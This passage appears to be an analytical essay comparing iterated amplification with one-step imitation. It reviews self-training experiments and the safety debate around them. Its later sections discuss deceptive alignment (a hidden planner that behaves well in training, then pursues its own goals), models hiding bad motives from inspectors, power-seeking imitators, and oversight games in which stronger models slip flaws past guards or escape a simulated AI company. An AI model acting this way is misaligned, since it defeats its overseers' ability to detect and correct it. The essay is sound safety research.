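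After several rounds, the questions are too large for a person to answer alone. People can still check a single step if they assume the subanswers are right, but then they miss any error that began at a lower level. Engineers would have to check each level when the model first learns it, and keep checking as H asks new kinds of subquestions.

Bowkis and colleagues add that human feedback is unreliable on tasks where people's judgement is systematically wrong. Training a model to win approval on such tasks removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The remaining mistakes are also the most likely to get through the next round's checks.

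## What have experiments comparing one round with many found?

Many experiments that repeat some form of the loop had an external checker, a test of answers that doesn't depend on the model or its overseer, such as the result of a game. A checker keeps errors from building up unnoticed from round to round, so these experiments show what repetition can do under good conditions. Christiano designed iterated amplification for tasks that lack a checker, where the evidence is more mixed.

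### Board games

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, ran the loop one step at a time in the board game Hex. Their first teacher was a search program that simulated 10,000 games before each move. The rules of Hex determined the winner of each simulated game, so the teacher had a built-in external check.

The experiment began with a single distillation. A network learned to copy 100,000 of the search program's moves, then 300,000 more from positions the network itself had reached. Playing without any search, it won 87 of 162 games against the search program. One distillation had produced a much faster player that was about as good as the search program, but not clearly better.

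The researchers then used the network to steer the search towards promising moves. The steered search won 97 per cent of its games against the plain one. Using the network halved the search's speed, but that hardly matters, because a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56 per cent of its games against the original. If every further doubling helped as much, the plain search would need more than 10,000 times as many simulations to match the steered one.

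Repeating the two steps brought further gains. Later networks, playing without search, comfortably beat the search programs from earlier in training. Anthony and colleagues also found that, for the same amount of computation, retraining the network after every 24,300 moves produced much stronger players than training in three rounds of 243,000 moves each.

AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, is the best-known result of this kind. DeepMind (2017) announced that it had won all 100 games against an earlier version that had beaten a human champion. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, also compares it with a player that imitated people once and added search. That player used a network of the same design, trained to predict human experts' moves. It was stronger at first, and its network remained better at predicting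 those moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of starting from random play.

The loop didn't make the final search unnecessary, however. Silver and colleagues trained a network for 40 days and rated it, without search, at 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means the stronger player should win about 75 per cent of the time. With five seconds of search per move, the same network reached 5,185. Without search it was slightly weaker than the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used search and had beaten the European champion. Even after 29 million practice games, the network had not learned most of the strength that search added.

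### Proofs and problems with known answers

Proof checkers offer the same kind of certainty outside games. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared repeated training with making more attempts. A language model suggested steps to a search program, and Lean, a proof checker, accepted or rejected the result. For eight rounds, the researchers trained the model on the proofs it had found, then searched again with the new model. In the control, they kept sampling from the first model without retraining it.

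On theorems held back for testing, the share that the model proved in one attempt rose from 56.3 to 62.6 per cent. Extra attempts could replace some of this training. With eight attempts per theorem, the first model proved 66.3 per cent, more than the last model did in one. With 64 attempts per theorem, the first model proved 72.0 per cent and the last 75.8. The researchers estimated that the loop still improved faster than the control would have if the control had spent all the loop's additional computation on further attempts.

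The two methods differed most on hard problems. Polu and colleagues generated 5,600 inequalities by combining well-known ones, with difficulty rated from zero to six by how deeply they were combined. They gave the model proofs of only 100 extra examples, all at difficulty one. Of the 800 problems at difficulty six, the loop proved only six and the control proved none. The loop was given no human proofs at that level, and it solved those six by first proving easier inequalities and training on those proofs.

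Training the strongest model with the loop took about 2,000 days of computing on one A100, a chip widely used for AI. Each proof attempt took about six minutes, so the same computation would have allowed nearly 2,000 attempts at each of the 244 competition problems used for validation. That might have been a reasonable choice for someone who wanted only to solve those problems.

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) compared one big round with several smaller ones, a small version of the test that Chantiel's proposal calls for. In each round, a version of Google's PaLM 2 language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems. The researchers kept up to ten solutions per problem that reached the correct final answer. They trained the original model on these solutions, and the improved model wrote the solutions for the next round.

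The largest model answered 41 per cent of the test problems correctly after two rounds and 41.9 per cent after three. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem gave 40.3 per cent. The loop raised the score by about 6.3 points in total, so the single larger round achieved roughly three-quarters of the gain. Some of the remaining 1.6 points may be noise. In another test, the model did slightly worse with 4,000 training problems than with 2,000. The researchers thought this might be chance variation, but repeating the runs cost too much.

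On programming problems, the first round brought most of the improvement, and further rounds made the model worse. Its performance on the training set of only 2,342 problems kept rising, so Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the model learned those particular problems instead of a general skill.

Voting also improved accuracy more than training did in this experiment. The original model got 44.0 per cent of the mathematics problems right when the researchers took the most common of its 64 answers, more than the trained model got with one answer. With the same voting, the trained model got 48.8 per cent. But voting takes 64 calls for every question.

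A loop like this might only help a model find answers more quickly that it could already have found with enough attempts. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) calls this amplification, in a different sense from Christiano's, and reserves "compounding" for loops whose gains speed up or whose models exceed what the original can reach with many attempts. The experiment used a small language for transforming text strings, with an interpreter that checks each answer exactly. The trained models did better than the original when both had few attempts, but in every training run the original overtook them when both had many.

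Singh and colleagues' trained model, by contrast, stayed ahead at every number of attempts they tried, though its lead was usually largest with one. Polu and colleagues' results on their hardest inequalities look more like compounding, since the control solved none of them, however many attempts it had. The results may differ because Polu and colleagues' problems increased in difficulty step by step, with enough easy ones at each level to prepare the model for the next.

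### Longer problems without correct answers

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) first trained a small network on two million correct sums with numbers of up to 16 digits. The numbers were written with the last digit first, which makes addition easier for such networks. In each later round, the network answered 50,000 sums with numbers one digit longer, and the researchers added its answers to the training data without checking them. The network eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

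This loop works without splitting questions because a network trained on 16-digit sums can usually add 17-digit numbers, so its own answers are good enough to learn from. Larger jumps are riskier. In multiplication, going straight to six-digit by six-digit problems after training on numbers of up to five digits worked badly, so the researchers lengthened one number at a time, by one digit per round.

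After seven rounds, the network got only 13.7 per cent of six-by-six multiplications right. Accuracy on ordinary addition, written with the leading digit first, also collapsed after a few rounds. Lee and colleagues call this an "error avalanche", in which wrong answers in one round's data make the next network worse, so that it produces even more wrong answers.

The researchers tried two filters that need no correct answers. One discarded any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch, since most of the wrong answers had left out digits or steps. With this filter, accuracy on ordinary addition stayed above 98 per cent for numbers up to 70 digits long. For the other filter, they trained five networks separately and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. This raised the accuracy of the training answers for five-by-six-digit multiplication from 31 to 93.3 per cent. After 31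 rounds with both filters, the networks were almost perfect at multiplying numbers up to nine digits long.

One experiment compared voting with an external checker on maze puzzles. The networks began with mazes whose shortest path had at most nine steps, and each round added one step. Without a filter, the loop collapsed. When three networks had to agree, it continued to 30 steps, and filtering with a program that checked every move and the end point did no better than the vote.

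This is the best result for reliability amplification in any of these experiments, but it may depend a lot on how Lee and colleagues made their voters. Each network started from different random numbers and trained separately, so they tended to make different mistakes, unlike copies of one language model. To get the same benefit, iterated amplification might have to train several versions of X in every round, which would take several times as much compute. The filter could also discard any question on which the networks disagreed and generate more. That works for making training data but doesn't help a user who has a particular question.

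Lee and colleagues then deliberately added errors to the data after rounds 5 and 20 and ran five more rounds. The network tolerated errors up to a certain level, beyond which its accuracy on longer sums fell sharply. It tolerated many more errors after round 20 than after round 5. Errors that resembled its own mistakes, such as dropped digits, did more damage than random numbers. The recurrence for compounding errors predicts roughly this kind of threshold.

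The network also memorised its mistakes. With further rounds, it became less accurate on examples it had once answered wrongly, although it often still learned the general rule. If a network was less than 98 per cent accurate on the next length of sum, training it on more of its own answers made it worse.

### Models that write their own questions

Several recent systems have a model write the questions as well as the answers. Typically, one copy learns to set questions that another copy finds difficult, and the system itself determines which answers to treat as correct. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the estimated accuracy of the training answers fell in two of these systems, from 79 to 63 per cent in R-Zero and from 72 to 61 per cent over three rounds in VisPlay.

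*AERO* (2026) reports an even lower figure. By the fifth round, a majority vote among the model's answers was right on only 35 per cent of the problems the system had set itself. Accuracy was much higher when the model tried to correct its own answers, but it also declined over the rounds. The system was designed to set increasingly hard problems, and on hard problems the model tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

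Harder questions seem to cause the drop in label accuracy. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the model labelled problems from an existing collection instead of inventing harder ones, and the accuracy of its labels rose steadily over three rounds. Iterated amplification is supposed to avoid the drop by splitting harder questions, which works only if splitting produces better answers.

*J-Zero* (2026) includes a small test of whether dividing a question into parts produces better answers. The system trains a judge on pairs of answers, assuming that one answer in each pair is better. In some pairs, the supposedly better answer came from dividing the question. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, preferred that answer only 21.1 per cent of the time in the first round, and less than half the time in each of the first three rounds. The model that divided the questions had just four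 billion parameters and no human help, so this is weak evidence about what H could do, but it suggests that a composite can be worse than the model it contains.

In other pairs, the answer assumed to be better came from the copy that had trained to solve problems. The outside model agreed with 87.9 per cent of those choices at first and with about 66 per cent later. The judge still improved on a separate judging test, so a model can gain from a loop even as its labels get worse.

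In *SCOPE*, Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) used tasks with no single right answer, such as planning and writing. One copy of a model writes a task based on a Wikipedia article. A second copy answers it by searching, without being shown the article. A third copy, which the researchers never train, reads the article, writes a list of criteria and grades the answer.

The average score of one seven-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks rose from 24.4 to 34.8 over three rounds. Training the same model on about 9,000 prompts from existing collections gave an average of 33.4. Two other models also improved in every round, though one of them finished slightly below the version trained on existing prompts.

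The loop needed safeguards. Without a check on task quality, the question-writer drifted towards generic tasks unrelated to the article. Without a length penalty, the answers kept getting longer, because the grader tended to score long ones higher. Kwan and colleagues noticed and fixed both problems, but subtler ones may be harder to spot on questions that people can't judge. The grader had also read the article containing the information the answer needed, an advantage that an overseer in iterated amplification often won't have.

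### Summaries of whole books

The most realistic test of repeated training with human judges comes from OpenAI. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarise novels. The researchers, who included Christiano, describe the method as a version of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task.

A simple program cuts the book into passages and the model summarises each one. The model then summarises groups of these summaries, and repeats this until one summary covers the book. People wrote example summaries at each level and chose the better of two attempts by the model. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received for that step, so nobody had to read the whole book. Collecting the same data from people who had read the books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

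Training began with passages from the start of each book, then added the summary that combines the first ten or so of them, and finally covered every level of the tree of summaries. To test the models, people read 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the models' summaries of them. Models trained only on those opening passages and their combined summary did about as well as models trained on the whole tree. The last whole-tree version of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, was noticeably worse than the one before it.

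Further training at higher levels therefore added nothing the readers could detect. One likely reason is that the task hardly changes from level to level, since summarising summaries is much like summarising a chapter. Another is that the model summarises its own summaries at the higher levels, so every change to the model changes its later training inputs. The 2018 training loop also had this problem of a moving target. Wu and colleagues thought this shift might have made training harder, but they didn't measure how much.

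Errors built up, and readers rated the summaries of whole books significantly lower than the separate steps. More than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, as some human summaries did, but the human summaries were far better on average. Splitting the books caused some mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model, which was given only that passage, summarized this as a marriage proposal.

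Imitation followed by training on people's choices between summaries did better than imitation alone, at least for the largest model, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the first method used much more data. In a more controlled test on single passages, a smaller model trained on 10,000 human-written summaries and 10,000 choices clearly beat one trained on 20,000 human-written summaries. Each choice also took people about a third as long as writing a summary.

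Wu and colleagues never distilled the tree into a single model that summarizes a whole book directly. The models of the time couldn't take in that much text, and most of the computation went into reading the passages, so a single model would have saved little. The experiment therefore tests whether people can train a model level by level, but it omits the distillation step that is supposed to save computation in iterated amplification.

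### How many rounds help?

In most studies of language models, the gains shrink quickly after two or three rounds. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) followed a three-billion-parameter model through four rounds of competition mathematics. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) trained a model to turn plain requests into spreadsheet formulas. The table shows their scores, and those of one model from Kwan and colleagues' study, as percentages or points on each study's own scale.

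| Study | Start | One round later | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* | 55.5 | 58.6 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.0 |
| *FormulaSPIN* | 70.1 | 72.5 | 74.1 | 74.9 | levels off |
| Kwan and colleagues, OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 | not run |

Gains can level off or reverse after a few rounds even when the system has a checker. *ImProver 2* (2026), a system that rewrites Lean proofs to make them shorter or better organised, did best after two or three rounds, depending on the goal, and then levelled off or got worse. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching, gained little or nothing after the second round.

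One cause is that the models run out of useful questions. *Better, Faster* (2026) ran five rounds on medical exam questions. Two established methods, including the one Singh and colleagues used, improved at first and then declined, possibly because their training data filled up with easy questions. A variant that collected more hard questions kept improving for all five rounds, though by less each time.

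*RemoteZero* (2026) offers more direct evidence. The system learns to reason about geographical images without labels. Its test accuracy rose from 63.2 per cent after the first round to 71.3 per cent after the sixth, but the last round added only half a point. The gains resumed when the researchers supplied new images instead of reusing the same set. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains a model to reason about images without outside data. It had gone from 53.0 to 56.6 per cent after five rounds and was still improving.

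Lee and colleagues' networks kept improving for dozens of rounds because each round gave them slightly longer problems. Similarly, a Go program that plays itself faces a stronger opponent as it improves. Iterated amplification should also have a supply of new questions, since H can ask harder ones whenever X improves. But as systems wrote themselves harder questions, the answers they trained on became less accurate. Without an external checker, the new questions that keep the loop going can also add errors to it.

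Deep Cogito says it already trains large models by iterated distillation and amplification. *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters trained this way, and *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) makes the same claim for models with up to 671 billion. The amplified system is the model itself, reasoning at length before it answers, and training then teaches it to reach the same conclusions with less reasoning. AI News' *Deep Cogito v2 open source AI hones its reasoning skills* reports that Cogito v2's chains of reasoning are 60 per cent shorter than those of DeepSeek R1, a rival model. But the two models also differ in their training data and methods, so the comparison can't show whether several rounds did better than one would have.

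## Is one imitation step safer than many rounds?

The experiments on repeated training mostly counted right answers. A model could improve on every such test and still pursue aims that its trainers would reject, and Christiano proposed amplification largely to avoid that outcome. Each scheme is safe only if several things go well:

| Scheme | Imitating people | Working as a group | Copying the group |
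|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | A model has to copy whatever a person would do, over long periods | Many copies have to behave well while organising themselves | Not needed |
| One large amplification | A model has to copy how a person does one short piece of work | A huge group has to behave well in a structure the designers chose | Not needed |
| Single distillation | The same, unless real people make up the group | The same | One model has to copy a far more capable group |
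| Iterated amplification | H′ has to copy how a person splits questions and combines answers | A small team has to behave well in every round | X has to copy a slightly stronger team in every round |

Most of the published argument is about whether imitating people is safe. Nearly every scheme requires that step, so if it is unsafe, the problem affects both plain imitation and the loop. Only the factors in the last two columns can make one step safer or more dangerous than many rounds.

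### Exact copies and near copies

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) argued in detail against relying on imitation in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, though he found imitation the most interesting idea in Christiano's plan.

If engineers want an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, they can easily test whether the program works and reward the AI when it does. But it's hard to test whether the program also does something else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out mobile-phone signals. An exact copy of a trustworthy programmer would avoid this problem, because it would write only the kinds of programs that the programmer would write.

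But exact copying is hard. Imitating the Go master Shusaku so well that a scholar couldn't tell the difference is harder than beating him. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Likewise, a machine that copied a person exactly would need all the person's abilities on top of its own, and Yudkowsky expected it to be a superintelligence. Less careful teams would probably build a dangerous AI before anyone built such a machine. Its builders would also have to get a superintelligence to copy faithfully, which is close to the problem that imitation was supposed to solve.

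An inexact copy that takes less compute might still be safe, depending on how it differs from the original. If the copy were exactly like Christiano but five IQ points lower, Yudkowsky would trust it nearly as much. If all we know is that people can't tell the copy from a human, it could have any harmful property that people can't detect. Keeping the copy's outputs numerically close to the person's doesn't help much either, since a clever adversary can do a lot of damage with small differences.

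Yudkowsky used D for the amount of imperfection a scheme tolerates. A D-imitation is an imperfect copy of a person, and a DD-imitation is an imperfect copy of a team of D-imitations. He wanted reason to believe that both would stay as good as the people they came from. On this point, a single step requires less, because one large amplification needs only D-imitations while the loop needs both.

One idea for getting trustworthy imitators was to train a million different predictors, compare them, and test them against a real person wherever they disagreed. Yudkowsky estimated how many tests this would take if each one used a day of a real person's work. If a dishonest predictor moves only a millionth of its probability onto harmful messages, each test lowers its odds against an honest predictor by about one part in a million. After seven million tests, the odds are e⁻⁷, or roughly one in a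 thousand. Some of a million dishonest predictors could do better than that by luck, so Yudkowsky doubled the number of tests to 14 million, which is about 56,000 working years.

Christiano thought a small, fixed number of tests per bad predictor would probably be enough. But he had become pessimistic about the approach, partly because a million predictors wouldn't be enough. He also agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, and thought even a tenfold one would almost certainly doom a scheme.

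Christiano's main reply was that he neither expected perfect imitation nor relied on it. He hoped that a smarter overseer, with some insight into the model's reasoning, could recognise when the model had chosen an action for its bad side effects. He also hoped for methods for finding the situations where a model would behave worst, or for showing that there were none. An imperfect imitator might then make many mistakes, but it wouldn't be working towards harm. Christiano said that if either turned out to be impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

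This relies much less on imitation and more on inspection, and the loop is supposed to supply the smarter overseer. The reply therefore works better for the loop than for plain imitation, where the overseers are people or other imitators at about the same level.

Language models have since provided some evidence. After GPT-3 appeared, one participant in a later debate argued that Yudkowsky's pessimism looked much worse than it had in 2018, because inexact imitations of people were doing useful work and broadly agreed with people about what one ought to do. An opponent answered that the difficulty would come with harder thinking, such as looking at an engineering puzzle and seeing the solution. Models have become far more capable since then, but the leading ones aren't pure imitators, so we can't infer from their success whether imitation alone would be both capable and safe.

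### Copying someone who plans

David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, raised the worry that a model trained to imitate people might seek power. People plan their decisions, and a flexible model that learns to predict those decisions will probably learn something similar to the planning, but not identical. For example, a person might plan a few years ahead and want a limited amount of money, while the model learns a simpler version without those limits. Power helps with almost any unlimited goal, so that model might seek it.

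Krueger listed three reasons for doubt. The person may know things the model doesn't, so the model's solution may look quite different from planning. Small copying mistakes may be harmless. Designers could restrict the model to types of program that can't plan. Krueger remained very uncertain about how much the problem matters.

Cohen and Hutter answer this worry as part of a general defence of imitation. Their main argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and training pushes a model away from terrible imitations. They say anyone who claims otherwise should make every step of the story plausible.

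Cohen and Hutter argue against Krueger that the model has to fit all its data at once. A model that acts like a person in most situations but plans without limits in a few would be an oddly complicated explanation of those data. The data also contain no unlimited planning. Even people who spend years making ever smaller computer chips don't take over the world first to improve their chances. If a model's planning left out a limit that people respect, the model would predict the wrong action whenever the limit mattered, and training would correct it. This seems a good answer for ordinary situations. It is weaker for situations unlike any in the data, where training hasn't corrected the model, and those are the situations Krueger worries about.

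Cohen and Hutter also consider deceptive alignment. In this story, a hidden planner forms inside the model and imitates people well during training so that the training leaves it alone. Once people start using the model, the planner pursues its own goals. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt this:

- The planner would have to believe that its outputs will one day affect a lasting world outside the computer. Nothing in imitation training requires that belief, since all that counts is the next prediction.
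- While it is pretending, the planner's only job is to let the part of the network that imitates people do its work. They compare this to a queen who never acts on her power: a rock could do the job. Training should replace the planner with something that simply always says yes, or put its weights to better use.

They concede that the second reason isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. The first also looks less secure for a model that has read a lot about how engineers train and release AI systems, because it has the relevant knowledge even if training gives it no particular reason to apply that knowledge to itself.

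The dispute can also be framed as whether a model plans because it is imitating people who plan, or imitates people as part of a plan. Today's language models look more like the first case, since it is much easier to get one to solve a problem by having it imitate someone solving it than by making the solution necessary for predicting some text. Some people expect this to change once models can work out what a person would do from general knowledge about people and the world, but nobody in the debate could say when.

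The history in Cohen and Hutter's main argument doesn't show what people would do if they were able to take over the world. In a forum discussion of their paper, a commenter who agreed with their conclusion pointed out that no one has taken over the world because no one has been able to. A defender of the argument replied that most people stop wanting more after a certain point, and that imitators would gain power slowly and in competition with one another. The commenter doubted this and expected at least a tenth of people to take ten trillion dollars without others' consent if they could keep it.

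This matters for plain imitation in particular. A million copies of one person, each working a hundred times faster than people do, would together have abilities no human has had. Even if each copy were an excellent imitation, the copies together would be in a situation that no recording covers.

The argument also doesn't apply directly to the strongest current models. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write that all leading language models learn from rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from a base model that only predicts. Christiano suggested a similar limit for amplification. Cohen and colleagues find that the penalty isn't a reliable safeguard when the base model is a learned predictor of a trusted person. They prefer an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, much like Cohen's 2019 household, although nobody has found a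 practical way to build one exactly.

### What later rounds pass on

A commenter on Krueger's post pointed out that the loop begins with a narrower imitation than Krueger had in mind, because H′ copies only the splitting and combining. The commenter added that the same problem comes back in the later distillations, where X has to copy a team that plans better than any one person.

Cohen and Hutter's main argument also gives less assurance of safety in later rounds, because it assumes the target is a person. After a few rounds, X is copying something unlike any human. Their point about the idle planner still applies, because a constant "yes" would be as useful in round six as in round one.

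In the 2018 loop, X keeps its weights from round to round. A tendency to do harm in some rare situation could stay in those weights for many rounds without affecting any training answer, and every later team would be made up of copies with the same tendency. Designers could start each round with a fresh model, but it would still learn from answers that the flawed model had helped to write. Copying errors already grow with depth, and a flaw like this could do much more harm than an occasional wrong answer. No experiment has yet settled how often it would happen.

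The rounds also give engineers repeated chances to inspect X. Hubinger describes a version in which the person and copies of the current model do this each time the target changes, using tools for reading a network's internals and trying to provoke X into bad behaviour. If they find a problem, they can fix it or abandon the approach before X becomes more capable.

This team is always at least as strong as anything X has learned to copy. But X might still become stronger than its teachers by finding a more compact way to do what they do, and Hubinger notes that it has to do this for the method to be practical. Hiding a bad motive may also be easier than finding one, so even a stronger team could miss it. The inspections therefore have to be frequent enough to catch deception early, before X gets good at concealing it.

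It may be easier to check for a property that rules out deception. Hubinger suggests myopia, meaning that a model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, and ignores the answer's consequences. A model that took consequences into account might give simpler, less useful answers to make the person consulting it easier to predict. Another option is to include the team's estimate of the risk of catastrophe in X's training. Both ideas need networks that people or their AI helpers can read well enough, which the loop may not produce.

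Critics often compare AI training with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who want many other things. Christiano replied that nothing in evolution checked what the creatures wanted, whereas engineers can guide training with a system nearly as smart as the one being trained. With a single distillation, the whole group would be a very capable inspector of the new model, but the model would have made one huge jump, with no series of slightly weaker models in which to notice a problem early.

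### When several checks beat one

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, worked out when a chain of small checks is better than one large one. They treat oversight as a game between a guard and a stronger model that tries to get past it. They first had language models play four such games: one in which the guard has to spot a flaw that the other model hid in a program, a simulated escape from an AI company, a debate before a judge, and the party game Mafia, in which five villagers look for one secret killer.

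They gave every model an Elo rating in each role and compared these ratings with its general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. Then they calculated what would happen if a trusted model checked a slightly stronger one, which then checked the next, in a chain where every check has to succeed.

In the simplest case, skill at the game rises one point for each point of general ability. Let D be the total gap in ability between the first guard and the final model, n the number of steps, and A the guard's head start when the two players are equally able. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

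p = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]ⁿ.

More steps make each gap D/n smaller, but they also add checks that can fail. For a gap of 1,200 points, which in an even game would mean odds of a thousand to one against the guard, the formula gives:

| Guard's head start at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps | Seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 points | 15% | 72% | 88% | 90% |
| 600 points | 3% | 25% | 52% | 57% |
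| 300 points | 0.6% | 2% | 6% | 7% |
| None | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

If catching is much easier than hiding, splitting the gap across many rounds turns a probable failure into a probable success. If the two are equally easy, or hiding is easier, one step is best, though it will almost certainly fail.

For the real games, the best chains had these chances of success at a gap of 400 points:

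- 51.7 per cent in debate
- 13.5 per cent in Mafia
- 10.0 per cent for hidden flaws in code
- 9.4 per cent in the simulated escape

The debate figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In debate, Mafia and the escape game, guards gain more from extra ability than their opponents do, and the best number of steps rose with the gap. In the hidden-flaw game, two steps were best for moderate gaps and one step for large ones. Attackers in this game gained more from extra ability than guards did, mainly because smarter attackers were more likely to write a flaw that worked at all. They weren't better at getting a working flaw past the guard.

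Engels and colleagues ran only single checks and calculated the results for chains. Their models misbehaved because they were instructed to. The formula also treats the checks as independent, but each model in the loop descends from the one before, so a guard may miss a flaw it shares with the model it checks.

Their chain is also weaker than amplification in one respect, because each guard is a single model. In amplification, the guard is a person with many copies of that model, so the gap at each step could be close to zero or even in the guard's favour. But the risk of a failure still grows with the number of checks. If each check succeeds 99 per cent of the time, ten in a row all succeed only about 90 per cent of the time.

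### Watching a million imitators

One large amplification avoids these later training steps. No model in it has learned to be much more capable than a person, and engineers can test the imitator thoroughly on the short tasks it will do. The power comes from the group of imitators working together, so the group as a whole also has to be safe.

Yudkowsky compared such a group to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. If the room can understand something that the person inside doesn't, the person's taste in food doesn't affect what the room orders from a restaurant. Similarly, good people can't make a plan good if each handles one fragment of it and none of them understands the plan.

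Christiano accepted this. The case for amplification, he said, is that systems go wrong because something in them is pushing towards a bad result, and designers can try to combine the copies without adding any such push. A commenter objected that even ordinary people who work for others have reasons to put their own interests first. Christiano answered that this was a goal he had not yet reached, and named three pushes that worried him:

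- People in the group might deliberately search for whatever works best, in order to keep up with competitors.
- Ideas that are good at spreading might spread through the group whether or not they are true.
- Some of the people might start scheming, at random or in particular situations.

Hubinger is more hopeful about HCH, the ideal version of this group. It contains only people, and designers can choose and instruct them, so all the effort in it should come from people who mean well. In an online discussion, Hubinger added that designers could tell them not to run arbitrary programs they don't understand. A commenter replied that human society is also just a lot of humans, and that it often does things no single intelligent person would decide to do.

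Another participant pointed out that HCH is trivially safe if its members refuse to answer anything except simple arithmetic, so calling it safe means little without specifying what it can do. Hubinger agreed and guessed that a carefully instructed group was more likely to be too weak than to be dangerous. That may be right, but designers would then be under pressure to relax the instructions whenever the group fell behind a rival system.

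The loop has this problem too, since with perfect copying X would learn to give the answers the group would give, including bad ones. The loop begins with small teams whose whole discussion a person can follow, so some bad habits might show up early. Others may appear only in large groups, and X could learn those without anyone having seen a large group at work.

The tree has one advantage over a trained X: it leaves a record. Every copy writes its questions and answers in ordinary language, so engineers can stop the work halfway and read them. At one minute each, reading all 1.1 million pieces of work behind a single answer would take a person about nine working years. Engineers could instead sample the record or have other imitators read it, although those readers might share the writers' faults. X produces the same answer in one call, with no discussion to read, so anyone who doubts the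 answer has to examine the network itself or rebuild part of the tree.
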